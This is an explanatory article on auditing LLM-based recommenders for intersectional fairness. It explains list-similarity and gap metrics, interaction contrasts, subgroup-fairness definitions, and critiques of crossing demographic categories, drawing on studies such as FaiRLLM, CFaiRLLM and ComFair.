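# Intersectional fairness in LLM-based recommendation: measuring bias across several user attributes at once

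## What an LLM recommender is and what a bias audit compares

A recommender system picks a short list of items that a person may want, such as films, songs, jobs or colleges, from a catalogue too long to browse. For most of the field's history, the usual method was collaborative filtering, in which a program records who watched or bought what and predicts that people whose past choices agree will continue to agree. The program treats a film as an identification number with ratings attached. An LLM recommender instead gives a description of the user in ordinary language to a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, and the model returns a list of titles.

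LLMs learn from huge collections of internet text, which contain many assumptions about what women, teenagers or Muslims like. If a request mentions that the user is a woman, those assumptions can change the films she is recommended, regardless of what she has watched. Sex, age, race and religion are therefore treated as *sensitive attributes*, which are user characteristics on which unequal treatment is a concern. Since 2023, researchers have audited LLM recommenders by adding such attributes to a request and measuring how the list of recommendations changes. The earliest audit added one attribute at a time. Later audits combine several, so an auditor can examine results for teenage women as well as for teenagers and women in general. In this literature, intersectional fairness means equal treatment across such combined groups.

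### From a viewing history to a list of titles

An LLM can do several jobs inside a recommender. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 papers, lists extracting preferences from reviews and histories, re-ranking candidates found by another program, writing explanations, and generating recommendations directly. When the LLM generates the recommendations, most of the engineering around it is text handling.

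The developer first has to turn a user's record into a prompt, the text sent to the model. *CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) gives a typical template for films. It summarises the genres and years the user favours, lists particular films with their year, genre and rating (*Chariots of Fire*, 1981, drama, 5 out of 5), and then asks for ten titles. A user's full history is usually too long to include, so the prompt contains only part of it, called the *user profile*. In that study, the film users had about 123 ratings each available for the prompt, and the prompt included ten.

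The model then writes its answer, drawing on the prompt and on what it learned in training. It isn't restricted to a catalogue, so it may return a film that does not exist, or a real one under a slightly different title. A second program therefore has to extract the titles and find the nearest match for each among the items on offer. Deldjoo and Di Noia did this with a standard string-matching tool and discarded weak matches. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on films, music and job titles, and accepted a match when its text-similarity score reached 0.75. Its prompts also differed, using up to ten of the user's recent items as history and up to ten later ones as examples of good recommendations. Each of these engineering choices can change the list that an auditor measures.

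A collaborative filter gives items a predicted score, and conventional fairness measures often compare those scores across groups. An LLM recommender returns only titles, so there is usually nothing else to measure. An auditor could restrict the model to a fixed set of candidates, as conventional tests do, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* that this would severely limit the recommender and no longer test it as people use it. They compared the lists of titles it returned instead.

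### Fairness to users and fairness to makers

A recommendation can be unfair to the user who receives it or to the people who make or sell the products. Item-side fairness concerns whether those makers and sellers get a reasonable chance of having their products appear. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias, reports that when products were otherwise identical, LLMs recommended known brands almost exclusively, and that the preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. Such a preference puts a new manufacturer at a disadvantage even if no customer is worse off.

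User-side fairness, which Deldjoo and Di Noia call consumer fairness, concerns the people who receive the recommendations. Audits that compare users by sex, age or ethnicity measure this kind of fairness. It can conflict with item-side fairness because, as Ma and colleagues point out, better personalisation for users may concentrate exposure on fewer items.

### The audit on one invented user

Imagine a user, Dana, who has given high ratings to *Alien*, *RoboCop* and *The Thing*. An auditor sends the model two requests. The *neutral prompt* contains the three films and a request for five more. The *attribute prompt* is the same text with one addition, that the user is a woman. Suppose the model returns these lists:

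| Rank | Neutral prompt | Attribute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Aliens* | *Aliens* |
| 2 | *The Matrix* | *Arrival* |
| 3 | *Total Recall* | *The Matrix* |
| 4 | *Predator* | *Gravity* |
| 5 | *Minority Report* | *Total Recall* |

Three titles appear in both lists and four appear in only one. The usual measure of *list similarity* is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items. With $R$ for the neutral list and $R^a$ for the attribute list:

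$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|R \cap R^a|}{|R \cup R^a|} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. When lists partly overlap, the score drops by more than the share of titles replaced. Replacing one title in a list of five lowers the score to 4/6, or 0.67, because the two lists now share four of six distinct titles. In a list of twenty, one replacement lowers it only to 19/21, or 0.90. Scores from audits with different list lengths are therefore hard to compare.

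Jaccard similarity does not depend on order, though a title at the top of a list presumably matters more to the user than one at the bottom. To account for order, Zhang and colleagues adapted a second measure, PRAG (from "pairwise ranking accuracy gap"; they add an asterisk to mark their version). PRAG is the share of all pairs of titles in the attribute list that agree with the neutral list. A pair agrees if its higher title also appears in the neutral list and ranks above the other one there. A title missing from the neutral list counts as ranking below everything in it. Dana's attribute list contains ten pairs, of which six agree, so PRAG is 0.6. If *Arrival* and *Gravity* moved to the top and the other three films kept their order, only three pairs would agree. PRAG would fall to 0.3, while Jaccard similarity would stay at 0.43.

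The printed divisor differs between papers, which matters when recomputing published scores. Zhang and colleagues divide by $K(K-1)/2$, the number of pairs in a list of $K$ titles. Deldjoo and Di Noia print $K(K+1)$ instead. With that divisor, two identical lists of ten would score 45/110, or about 0.41, but their paper reports values above 0.8, so the printed divisor is presumably a mistake.

Dana's two lists prove nothing about women in general. The auditor repeats the comparison for many users and averages the similarity within each group. Suppose the average is 0.48 for women and 0.60 for men. Zhang and colleagues proposed two summary scores for the distance between groups. The Sensitive-to-Neutral Similarity Range (SNSR) is the highest group average minus the lowest:

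$$\text{SNSR} = \max_a \overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \min_a \overline{\text{Sim}}(a) = 0.60 - 0.48 = 0.12$$

The Sensitive-to-Neutral Similarity Variance (SNSV) is, despite its name, the standard deviation of the group averages. With $n$ groups and $\mu$ for the mean of their averages:

$$\text{SNSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_a \left(\overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \mu\right)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is 0.54 and each group is 0.06 away from it, so SNSV is 0.06. With two groups, SNSV is always half of SNSR, so it can add information only when there are three or more groups. If the auditor groups the same users by age and finds 0.48 for teenagers, 0.54 for young adults and 0.60 for older adults, SNSR is again 0.12, but SNSV drops to 0.049 because one group is at the mean. Both formulas give every group the same weight, regardless of its size.

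### What the two scores mean

In this scheme, a higher SNSR or SNSV means more unfairness. Zhang and colleagues compare each group's list with a neutral list, rather than comparing women's lists with men's, because some users don't disclose their sex or race, often for privacy, and those users get the neutral list. If the neutral list is more similar to what the model gives self-declared men than to what it gives self-declared women, a woman who doesn't state her sex gets recommendations closer to the men's. The group whose list is more similar to the neutral list is the advantaged one.

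SNSR therefore measures how unevenly the lists change across groups, and a large change doesn't affect it if the change is the same size for every group. A model that replaced the whole neutral list for every group would score a perfect 0. A model that gives women and men quite different films can also score 0. Suppose the neutral list is A, B, C, D, E, women get A, B, C, F, G and men get C, D, E, H, I. Both groups' lists have a similarity of 3/7 to the neutral list, so SNSR is 0, even though the women's and men's lists share only one of their nine distinct titles.

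A gap does not prove harm, because a changed list may reflect a real difference in taste, as Ma and colleagues note. *FairEvalLLM* (Deldjoo, 2024) therefore treats sensitivity to user attributes as one of several dimensions of fairness.

Another, more practical objection is that few people state their sex when they ask for a film, and a company could delete such words from the request. Deldjoo and Di Noia reply that some users do volunteer these details in the hope of better suggestions, and that a person's history and behaviour can reveal them anyway. The first point seems right. The second uses prompts that state an attribute to stand in for histories that only hint at it. This relies on an assumption that the basic audit doesn't test, which is that a model reacts to the word "female" much as it reacts to a history that suggests the user is a woman.

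### FaiRLLM: one attribute at a time

The procedure comes from FaiRLLM, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 and described as the first investigation of fairness in LLM recommendation. It involves no real users. The neutral prompt introduces someone as a fan of a named singer or director and requests a list of song or film titles. The attribute prompt adds a word or phrase before "fan", such as "female" or "Buddhist". The team used 500 popular singers from an MTV list and 500 directors with many popular, well-rated productions on the film database IMDb. They paired each name with every value of eight attributes: age, country, gender, continent, occupation, race, religion and physique.

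In that design, the female and male fans admire the same 500 singers, so a difference between their averages cannot come from a difference in their tastes.

The team asked ChatGPT for lists of twenty titles and set its temperature, which governs how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero so that the runs would be repeatable. For most attributes, the lists changed more for some values than for others, and the gaps were generally larger for films than for music. Across religions, the average Jaccard similarity of the music lists ranged from 0.65 to 0.71, an SNSR of 0.055. Across races, the average for the film lists ranged from 0.33 to 0.49, an SNSR of 0.166, which is roughly the difference between keeping ten of the neutral titles and keeping thirteen. For physique ("fat" and "thin"), the gap in music was only 0.003. Among the continents, "African" was the disadvantaged value, and it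 remained disadvantaged relative to "American" when the team misspelt the words or wrote the prompts in Chinese.

Each attribute prompt in FaiRLLM contained a single attribute, however. A fan could be African or female but never an African woman.

Later audits have applied the same method to other models. *FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, added personality traits, and combined a race or gender with an occupation in some prompts. In one illustration, a neutral request for science fiction returned *Blade Runner 2049* and *The Matrix*, while a prompt describing the user as a Middle Eastern female professor returned *Lawrence of Arabia* and *The King's Speech*. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash again, still using SNSR and SNSV.

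### CFaiRLLM: several attributes at once

The word "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) discusses a suit by five Black women against General Motors. The court would hear a claim about race or a claim about sex, but not a combination of the two. It found no sex discrimination because the company had been hiring women, though the women it hired were white. Crenshaw argued that looking at race and sex separately hid what happened to Black women, whose experience was "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

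In studies of language models, the word has a more limited meaning. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its usage as a narrower, measurable part of the idea: whether a model's behaviour differs across groups that combine attributes. An *intersectional group* is all users who share such a combination, such as teenage women, and a *single-attribute group* is all users who share one value, such as women.

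Deldjoo and Di Noia brought intersectional groups into the FaiRLLM procedure. They objected that the original counted any change in the list as a sign of bias, even a change that suited the user, and that it tested each attribute separately. Their framework, CFaiRLLM, replaces the imaginary fans with real people, 150 users from each of two public datasets. MovieLens-1M contains film ratings, and LastFM-1K lists songs people played. Deldjoo and Di Noia converted the LastFM-1K play counts to a five-point rating scale. They then split the records in both datasets by date. They used the earlier part for the user profile, with ten items per prompt, and kept the later part out of the prompt as evidence of what each user went on to choose.

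The users fall into two groups by sex and three by age (teen, young and adult), which makes six intersectional groups. For each user, the model produced a list of ten titles from a neutral prompt and further lists from prompts that stated the user's sex, age group, or both. Deldjoo and Di Noia also varied how they sampled the ten history items in each profile (random, top-rated or most recent). With four prompts and three sampling rules, a full set is twelve requests per user. Their attribute template states, for example, that the user is female and then, unlike FaiRLLM's, tells the model to take this into account. The models, both old by now, were GPT-3.5 and what the paper calls "GPT-4.0 mini", presumably OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

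They scored the lists on list similarity and *preference match*. They measured list similarity with Jaccard and PRAG, as in FaiRLLM. For preference match, they removed from both lists every title not in the user's held-out history, then computed the overlap of what remained. SNSR and SNSV summarise either score across the groups.

CFaiRLLM uses real users, which makes the test more realistic, but the women and men in it have different viewing records. A gap between their averages can reflect those records as well as the model's response to the word "female". FaiRLLM's design ruled out differences in viewing records as an explanation.

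CFaiRLLM's main claim is that combining attributes widens fairness gaps. Deldjoo and Di Noia report that the largest disparities typically appeared when they combined sex and age, most noticeably in the music data. They attribute this to stereotyping, because "young adult female" gives a model more information than "female" and might lead it to recommend popular chart acts instead of the indie bands a listener prefers. This is plausible, but the comparison is between a range over six groups and a range over two or three, all drawn from the same 150 users, so each of the six averages is based on fewer people. The larger SNSR may come from how the model responds to a combined description or from how the auditor divided the users, and the score alone does not show which.

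## Choosing the groups: what checks on one attribute at a time can miss

The gap an audit reports depends partly on which users the auditor compares. CFaiRLLM compared six groups that combined sex and age. A simpler audit would compare women with men and, separately, one age band with another. That audit can find no gap while some users get much worse results than others, even with unlimited data and no noise.

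### The same gap with and without an interaction

Suppose an audit covers equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men. The scores below are group averages on a measure where higher is better, such as the list similarity that FaiRLLM used.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Older | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| All ages | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

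Women and men both average 0.45, and so do young and older users. SNSR is therefore 0 for both sex and age, but 0.30 across the four intersectional groups. Being young lowers the score by 0.30 for women and raises it by 0.30 for men, a pattern statisticians call a crossover interaction, and the two effects cancel in every single-attribute average.

In the next table, being young costs every user 0.15 and being a woman costs every user 0.15. Young women pay both costs.

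| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Older | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| All ages | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.45 |

Young women again score 0.30, and SNSR across the four groups is again 0.30. This time, a single-attribute audit would find a gap of 0.15 for sex and another of 0.15 for age. The intersectional gap is twice as large as either because the two gaps add up for young women, with no extra effect from being both young and female.

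The interaction contrast separates the two cases. It is the effect of being young among women minus the effect of being young among men:

$$I = (\text{young women} - \text{older women}) - (\text{young men} - \text{older men})$$

For the crossover table, $I = (0.30 - 0.60) - (0.60 - 0.30) = -0.60$. For the additive table, $I = (0.30 - 0.45) - (0.45 - 0.60) = 0$.

An auditor can also calculate how far one group's score is from the score predicted from its attributes. The prediction is the average for the group's sex plus the average for its age band, minus the overall average. For young women in the crossover table, the prediction is 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45, and their actual score is 0.15 lower. In the additive table, the prediction is 0.375 + 0.375 − 0.45 = 0.30, which matches their actual score. With four groups of equal size, each group's departure from its prediction is a quarter as large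 as the contrast, which is why the contrast of −0.60 looks so large beside a gap of 0.30.

The auditor needs only the lowest group averages to find out who is worst served. Poor recommendations are just as bad for a young woman whether or not the effects of sex and age simply add up. The contrast shows whether the combination matters beyond those separate effects, which affects the remedy. Removing the effect of sex and then the effect of age would make all four groups equal in the additive case, but in the crossover case neither attribute has an average effect to remove.

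*On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) uses the same contrast to define three kinds of discrimination. The additive pattern is "multiple" discrimination. Discrimination is "intersectional" only when the contrast is not zero and neither attribute has an effect of its own, and a mixture of the two is "compounded". The distinction matters legally because a person who suffers additive discrimination can bring a separate complaint about each attribute. The paper's example of purely intersectional discrimination is *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, in which age and sexual orientation together produced a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone.

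They then simulated loan decisions with each kind of bias and applied several published measures of intersectional fairness. The measures responded more strongly to additive bias than to interactions. SNSR has a similar weakness, since it is 0.30 in both tables above. However, Kanubala and Valera's simulation adds the effects together and then converts the sum into a probability with a non-linear function. Effects that are additive before this conversion generally aren't additive in the probabilities, so the "additive" data can contain some interaction by their own definition.

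The same problem affects any audit, because whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. In the additive table, young men score 75% as high as older men (0.45 against 0.60), while young women score only 67% as high as older women (0.30 against 0.45). An auditor who compares differences finds no interaction, while one who compares ratios finds a modest one, so an auditor who reports a small contrast should say which scale it is on. A crossover, where being young helps men and hurts women, appears on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

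Large interactions occur in real systems. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) gives the error rates that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in three commercial programs for classifying faces by gender. The programs misclassified 0.0 to 0.3% of white men, 1.7 to 7.1% of white women, 0.7 to 12.0% of Black men and 20.8 to 34.7% of Black women. These ranges show that the effects of race and gender are not additive. Even with the highest figures for white women and Black men and the lowest for the other two groups, the contrast is 20.8 − 7.1 − 12.0 + 0.0 = 1.7 percentage points, so it is positive for all three programs.

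### What single-attribute results can and cannot guarantee

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, gave the crossover problem its usual name in computer science. In their example, a program approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, yet the program rejects every Black woman. The interaction contrast is −2, the most extreme value possible for rates between 0 and 1. Such violations can arise without anyone intending them, and Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme ones when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

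They propose checking a very large family of subgroups at once. They accept that no auditor can check every conceivable subgroup, because the people a program gets wrong are also a subgroup, so any imperfect program is "unfair" to them. They also weight each disparity by the group's share of the population, which makes the result easier to estimate from a sample.

That weighting can hide bias against small groups. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, give the example of a program that approves 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its approval rate is 0.35 below the overall rate, and the weighted disparity is 0.175. If the minority is 5% of the population, the gap grows to 0.665, but the weighted disparity falls to 0.033. The measured disparity is about five times smaller, even though the program treats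 each person the same way in both cases. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that with a tolerance of 0.01, a group smaller than 1% of the population has no protection. SNSR avoids this problem because it ignores group size, but that exposes it to noise in the smallest groups.

Foulds and colleagues propose an unweighted alternative, differential fairness. It compares the probability of each outcome between every pair of groups and takes the largest ratio it finds. The score, $\epsilon$, is the natural logarithm of that ratio, so 0 means equal treatment. They illustrate it with invented university admissions, adapted from a medical dataset:

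| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | |

Within each race, the university admits gender A more often, but overall it admits gender B more often. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate. Checking gender alone would therefore make the wrong gender look disadvantaged. It would also show only a small gap, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.233, compared with 0.867 for race alone and 1.511 for the four intersectional groups. The intersectional value is high because the university refuses 31% of gender B applicants in race 2 but only 7% of gender A applicants in race 1. However, the interaction between gender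 and race is small. Gender A's advantage is about 6 percentage points in race 1 and 4 in race 2, a difference of only 2 points. Most of the larger intersectional gap comes from adding the separate effects of gender and race.

Foulds and colleagues prove that this ordering always holds: $\epsilon$ for any single attribute, or for any smaller combination of attributes, is never higher than $\epsilon$ across the full intersectional groups. The admission rate for gender A, for example, is a weighted average of its rates in the two races, so it must lie between them. Merging groups therefore can't widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates. An auditor who has shown that rates are nearly equal across the intersectional groups doesn't need to check gender or age separately. But nearly equal rates on each attribute separately don't guarantee nearly equal rates across the intersectional groups,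 as the crossover table shows.

The same reasoning applies to SNSR if the auditor regroups the same scores, but LLM audits often don't do this. CFaiRLLM used separate prompts for sex alone and for sex with age. The model writes different lists for each, so the single-attribute gap could in principle be larger than the gap for sex and age combined.

Checking every intersection takes a lot of data, so an evaluator may want to estimate the intersectional gap from the single-attribute gaps instead. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, measure a gap as the logarithm of a ratio, as Foulds and colleagues do. They prove that single-attribute results determine the intersectional gap exactly if the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who receive the same outcome. Sex and age are independent, for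 example, if the age distribution is the same for each sex.

The crossover table meets the first of these conditions but not the second. If its scores are converted to approval rates, two thirds of the women approved are older and two thirds of the men approved are young. Molina and Loiseau give a similar counterexample in which two groups have an approval rate of 1/4 and two have a rate of 3/4. Every single-attribute rate is one half, but the intersectional $\epsilon$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

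They acknowledge that real data will almost never meet both conditions. Algebra shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome and two attributes, both conditions can hold only if one of the attributes has no effect. The result is useful in practice for the approximation it suggests, which is to add up the largest single-attribute gaps. If some attributes are strongly related, the auditor can first merge them into one, as far as the data allow, and then add up the gaps for the merged attributes.

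Molina and Loiseau tested this on a program that predicts poverty from the 1990 US census, using sets of eight attributes from nearly 2.5 million records. The approximation came reasonably close to the true intersectional gap, and merging attributes improved it. Their formal upper bounds were too loose to be very useful. On simulated data with random patterns across ten attributes, the simple sum was close to zero whatever the true gap, because the effects cancelled as they do in the crossover table. The census result is encouraging, but it concerns a conventional classifier, so an auditor has to measure whether single-attribute results predict the intersections well for an LLM recommender.

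### ComFair: adding an attribute to existing tests

The largest recent experiment with combined attributes tests language models in general, not recommenders. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ComFair, a set of 479,066 test items built from older single-attribute bias tests. Each new item is paired with an original and differs from it only by one or more added attributes, so "female employee" might become "older female employee". The team tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of them among the strongest now available.

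In the recognition task the model decides whether a text is biased, and in the selection task it picks an answer from several options. Items in both tasks have a correct answer, and the team reports two rates for them. The rate of new errors is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after the insertion. The rate of masked errors is the share of originally wrong answers that became right. The team calls these errors "masked" because a better score on the new item can hide a failure on the old one. The table gives both rates for half of the models on the recognition task, after the team added a race to items about gender.

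| Model | New errors, "Black" added | Masked errors, "Black" added | New errors, "White" added | Masked errors, "White" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% | 47% | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 52% | 17% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 52% | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5% | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are large changes for one inserted word, and an overall score would hide much of them because they go in both directions. The zeros for Qwen3-8B are less impressive than they look, because a model that called every text biased would also give the same answer with or without the added race. Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is 0.891 in both conditions, and such a model would get that score if about four in five texts were biased.

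On the selection task, nine of the ten models made new errors in fewer than 3% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B made them in 8 to 11%. Some masking rates are very high. GPT-5-mini's was 100% when the team added "White", but that model had made so few mistakes to begin with that the figure must be based on only a few items.

In other tasks, the models continued a text or replied in a conversation, and GPT-5.2 scored the results for bias from 0 to 100. When the team added "White" to prompts about gender, all ten models' continuations were scored as more biased, by 1 to 11 points. Adding "Black" raised the score for six models and lowered it for four. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 about the direction of the change in 35 of 40 comparisons.

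Adding attributes also changed which models looked fairest. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that the rankings often became unstable, and that adding several attributes sometimes disturbed them further. In the recognition results for gender, for instance, Llama-3.3-70B fell from eighth of ten to last once the items mentioned that people were Black. The team takes this instability as a sign that fairness isn't simply additive across attributes. That conclusion is too strong, because models that responded to race and gender additively, but by different amounts, could still change rank. Finding an interaction requires comparing the effect of adding "Black" to items about women with its effect on items about men, but the published rates pool the two.

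The team also tested whether any extra word would change the answers by inserting "standing" in the same position for five models on the selection task. F1 fell by 0.008 on average, compared with a rise of 0.102 for "Black" and 0.025 for "White", which suggests that the demographic meaning matters. However, the main selection results for the same five models show average changes of less than 0.01 for either race. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the team ran every item only once. ComFair is good evidence that a verdict reached with one attribute may change when another is added, but it offers little guidance on how often this would happen with lists of films or jobs.

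### Which attributes and how many groups

Anti-discrimination law typically protects 10 to 20 attributes, according to Molina and Loiseau. CFaiRLLM covers two of them. It uses real users, so it could only cover attributes recorded in the datasets. FaiRLLM's invented fans could have any attribute, but they have no later viewing record, so the auditor can't check whether the recommendations were good.

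The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. With $n$ two-valued attributes there are $2^n$ intersectional groups, so ten attributes give 1,024. Also checking the groups defined by fewer attributes brings the total to 59,048, so it helps that a guarantee for the finest groups covers the rest. Real attributes often have more than two values. For a plausible European audit with three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, Himmelreich and colleagues count $2^3 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592$ groups, without including age.

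A recommender audit runs out of users long before that. CFaiRLLM uses 150 users per dataset, which would put 25 in each of its six groups if they divided evenly. Adding the five races used in ComFair would make 30 groups of five people. Estimates for groups that small are very noisy, and dividing the users more finely also tends to raise SNSR regardless of the model's behavior.

Using fewer, broader categories makes the averages steadier, but a broad category can hide a crossover just as a single attribute can. If 15-year-old girls score 0.30 and 25-year-old women score 0.60, an auditor who puts equal numbers of both into a group called "young women" will report 0.45 and miss the gap between them. Because the choice of age limits can change the findings, the auditor should set them before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to keep moving the limits until a gap appears or disappears.

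*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls for a principled, data-driven way to decide how finely to divide a population. For now, it is sensible to start with attributes that people are likely to mention to a recommender or that the model may stereotype, and to cross those that an auditor has a specific reason to expect will interact. Sex and age are a reasonable pair for films, since studios market many films to teenage girls or to middle-aged men. For a job recommender, sex and parenthood might matter more. The auditor can then test the remaining attributes one at a time and state that the audit hasn't covered their combinations.

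Missing data limits the choice further. If a dataset records sex only as female or male, an audit based on it can't measure how the model treats non-binary users. This may exclude people for whom combinations matter a great deal. Foulds and colleagues cite a survey of 6,450 transgender and gender non-conforming people in which people of colour, especially Black respondents, experienced the most serious discrimination. Dropping users who leave a field blank creates a similar problem if people who expect bad treatment are more likely to leave it blank, because the audit then excludes some of the users it most needs to cover. The auditor can at least report how many users were dropped and compare their results from the neutral prompt with everyone else's.

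### Whether crossed categories capture intersectionality

Some scholars object that none of this is intersectionality. Kong argues that computer scientists have focused on the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, when intersectionality concerns the intersection of forms of oppression, such as racism and sexism. On this view, an auditor who finds high error rates for Black women's faces must still ask why the training images show so few Black women, who collected the images, and why the companies involved employed so few people who might have noticed.

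Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* after reviewing 30 AI fairness papers that discuss intersectionality. Most of the papers reduced it to a fairness score across demographic subgroups, with little attention to social context. Their mentions of power were mostly about power within the process of building AI. CFaiRLLM would fit that description because its formulas treat teenage boys and teenage girls identically and don't reflect which group has historically had less say over the films that studios make.

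Kong adds a dilemma about choosing groups. An auditor who wants parity for every combination of attributes has to keep splitting groups until each contains one person. The Blog of the APA's *Unfairness in AI* (2022) gives the example of Black women who are also working-class, queer and disabled. An auditor who stops splitting sooner has picked some groups over others and may have hidden the unfairness the audit was meant to reveal.

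The critics don't ask auditors to stop comparing groups. Kong says that fairness research need not abandon categories but should examine them in relation to power, and Ovalle and colleagues write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". Crenshaw's argument about General Motors also relied on comparing groups, since the women the company had hired were white. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that leaving out small groups is a real failing but says that evaluating every subgroup that can be evaluated still has merit.

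This reply seems right but limited. A table of scores by sex and age can show that teenage women get worse recommendations, which is worth knowing whatever the cause. It can't show that sexism produced the gap, and an interaction contrast of zero doesn't show that sexism is absent, because two additive disadvantages can both be unjust. The dilemma about splitting is harder to resolve. An auditor who knows who has faced discrimination, and in which markets, has reasons to choose some combinations over others, so the choice need not be arbitrary, but it will still leave some people out.

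## Putting several attributes into the prompt

An auditor chooses separately which attributes to state in the prompt and which to use for grouping users. The auditor can group users by sex and age without telling the model either, or state both in every prompt and compare only women with men. Audits often change both choices together. CFaiRLLM, for example, went from stating sex and comparing two groups to stating sex and age and comparing six.

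### Separating the prompt from the grouping

The two choices form a grid:

| The prompt states | Two groups (sex) | Three groups (age) | Six groups (sex and age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Quality only | Quality only | Quality only |
| Sex | Usual audit | Available | Available |
| Age | Available | Usual audit | Available |
| Sex and age | Available | Available | Usual audit |

Deldjoo and Di Noia compared the three cells marked "usual audit". The cells marked "available" need no new requests to the model, because the auditor only has to average the existing lists differently. List similarity is useless in the top row because the neutral list always matches itself, but the auditor can still compare how often the lists contain items that users went on to choose.

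Cells in the same column differ only in the prompt, while cells in the same row use the same lists but group the users differently. Suppose SNSR is 0.04 for the two sexes when the prompt states only sex, and 0.12 for the six groups when it states both attributes. If the lists from the two-attribute prompt give 0.05 for the two sexes, the longer description accounts for 0.01 of the 0.08 increase and the finer grouping for the other 0.07. The split depends somewhat on which change is made first. If the lists from the sex-only prompt give 0.10 for the six groups, changing the grouping first attributes 0.06 to the grouping and 0.02 to the longer description. It is therefore best to report all four numbers. CFaiRLLM's published averages allow a rough version of this calculation.

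Rampisela and colleagues chose which attributes to state in the prompt separately from which to use for grouping users. Their prompts stated either no sensitive attributes or three (for films, sex, age and whether the user worked), and they grouped the same users by one, two or three attributes. They scored each list by whether it contained items the user later chose, with more credit for items near the top. For GLM-4-9B, the model they examined most closely, the gaps between groups widened as they added attributes to the grouping, even though the prompt stated none of them. The lists were the same for every grouping, so the wider gaps can't have come from the model responding to a combination of attributes in the prompt.

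Stating the attributes in the prompt had a less consistent effect. Across the twelve intersectional film groups, the standard deviation of the group averages rose from 0.085 to 0.125 for Ministral-8B, fell from 0.093 to 0.077 for Qwen2.5-7B and barely changed for the other two models. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that including the attributes generally made little difference, except for Ministral on music, where the average quality score fell from 0.310 to 0.208. This seems a fair overall summary, though the smallest film group had only two members, so one user could noticeably change the film figures.

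### Own attributes or every combination

In CFaiRLLM, each prompt states only the user's own sex and age. This own-attribute design leaves about 25 users in each intersectional group. In a crossed design, the auditor instead pairs every user's history with every combination of attributes, whether or not it is true of that user. An adult man's ten films then go to the model six times, once with each label, including "teenage girl". This gives 150 lists per label instead of about 25. FaiRLLM used a similar design, but with invented fans rather than real user histories, and with only one attribute at a time.

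The crossed design also needs more requests. The own-attribute design takes four prompts per user (neutral, sex, age, and both), while the crossed design takes twelve (one neutral, two for sex, three for age, and six for the combinations). For 150 users, that is 1,800 requests instead of 600, before the auditor varies anything else.

The crossed design improves precision by more than the group sizes suggest, because it compares each user's scores under both labels. Suppose similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across users. In the own-attribute design, the gap between two separate groups of 25 has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of $0.20\sqrt{2/25} \approx 0.057$. In the crossed design, all 150 users receive both labels, and if each user's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to $0.20/\sqrt{150} \approx 0.016$. A true gap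 of 0.05 would be hard to detect in the own-attribute design and fairly clear in the crossed one.

Crossing also allows the auditor to calculate the interaction for each user separately. Let $S_u$ be the similarity between user $u$'s neutral list and the list for a given label. For two age bands, the contrast is:

$$I_u = [S_u(\text{young woman}) - S_u(\text{older woman})] - [S_u(\text{young man}) - S_u(\text{older man})]$$

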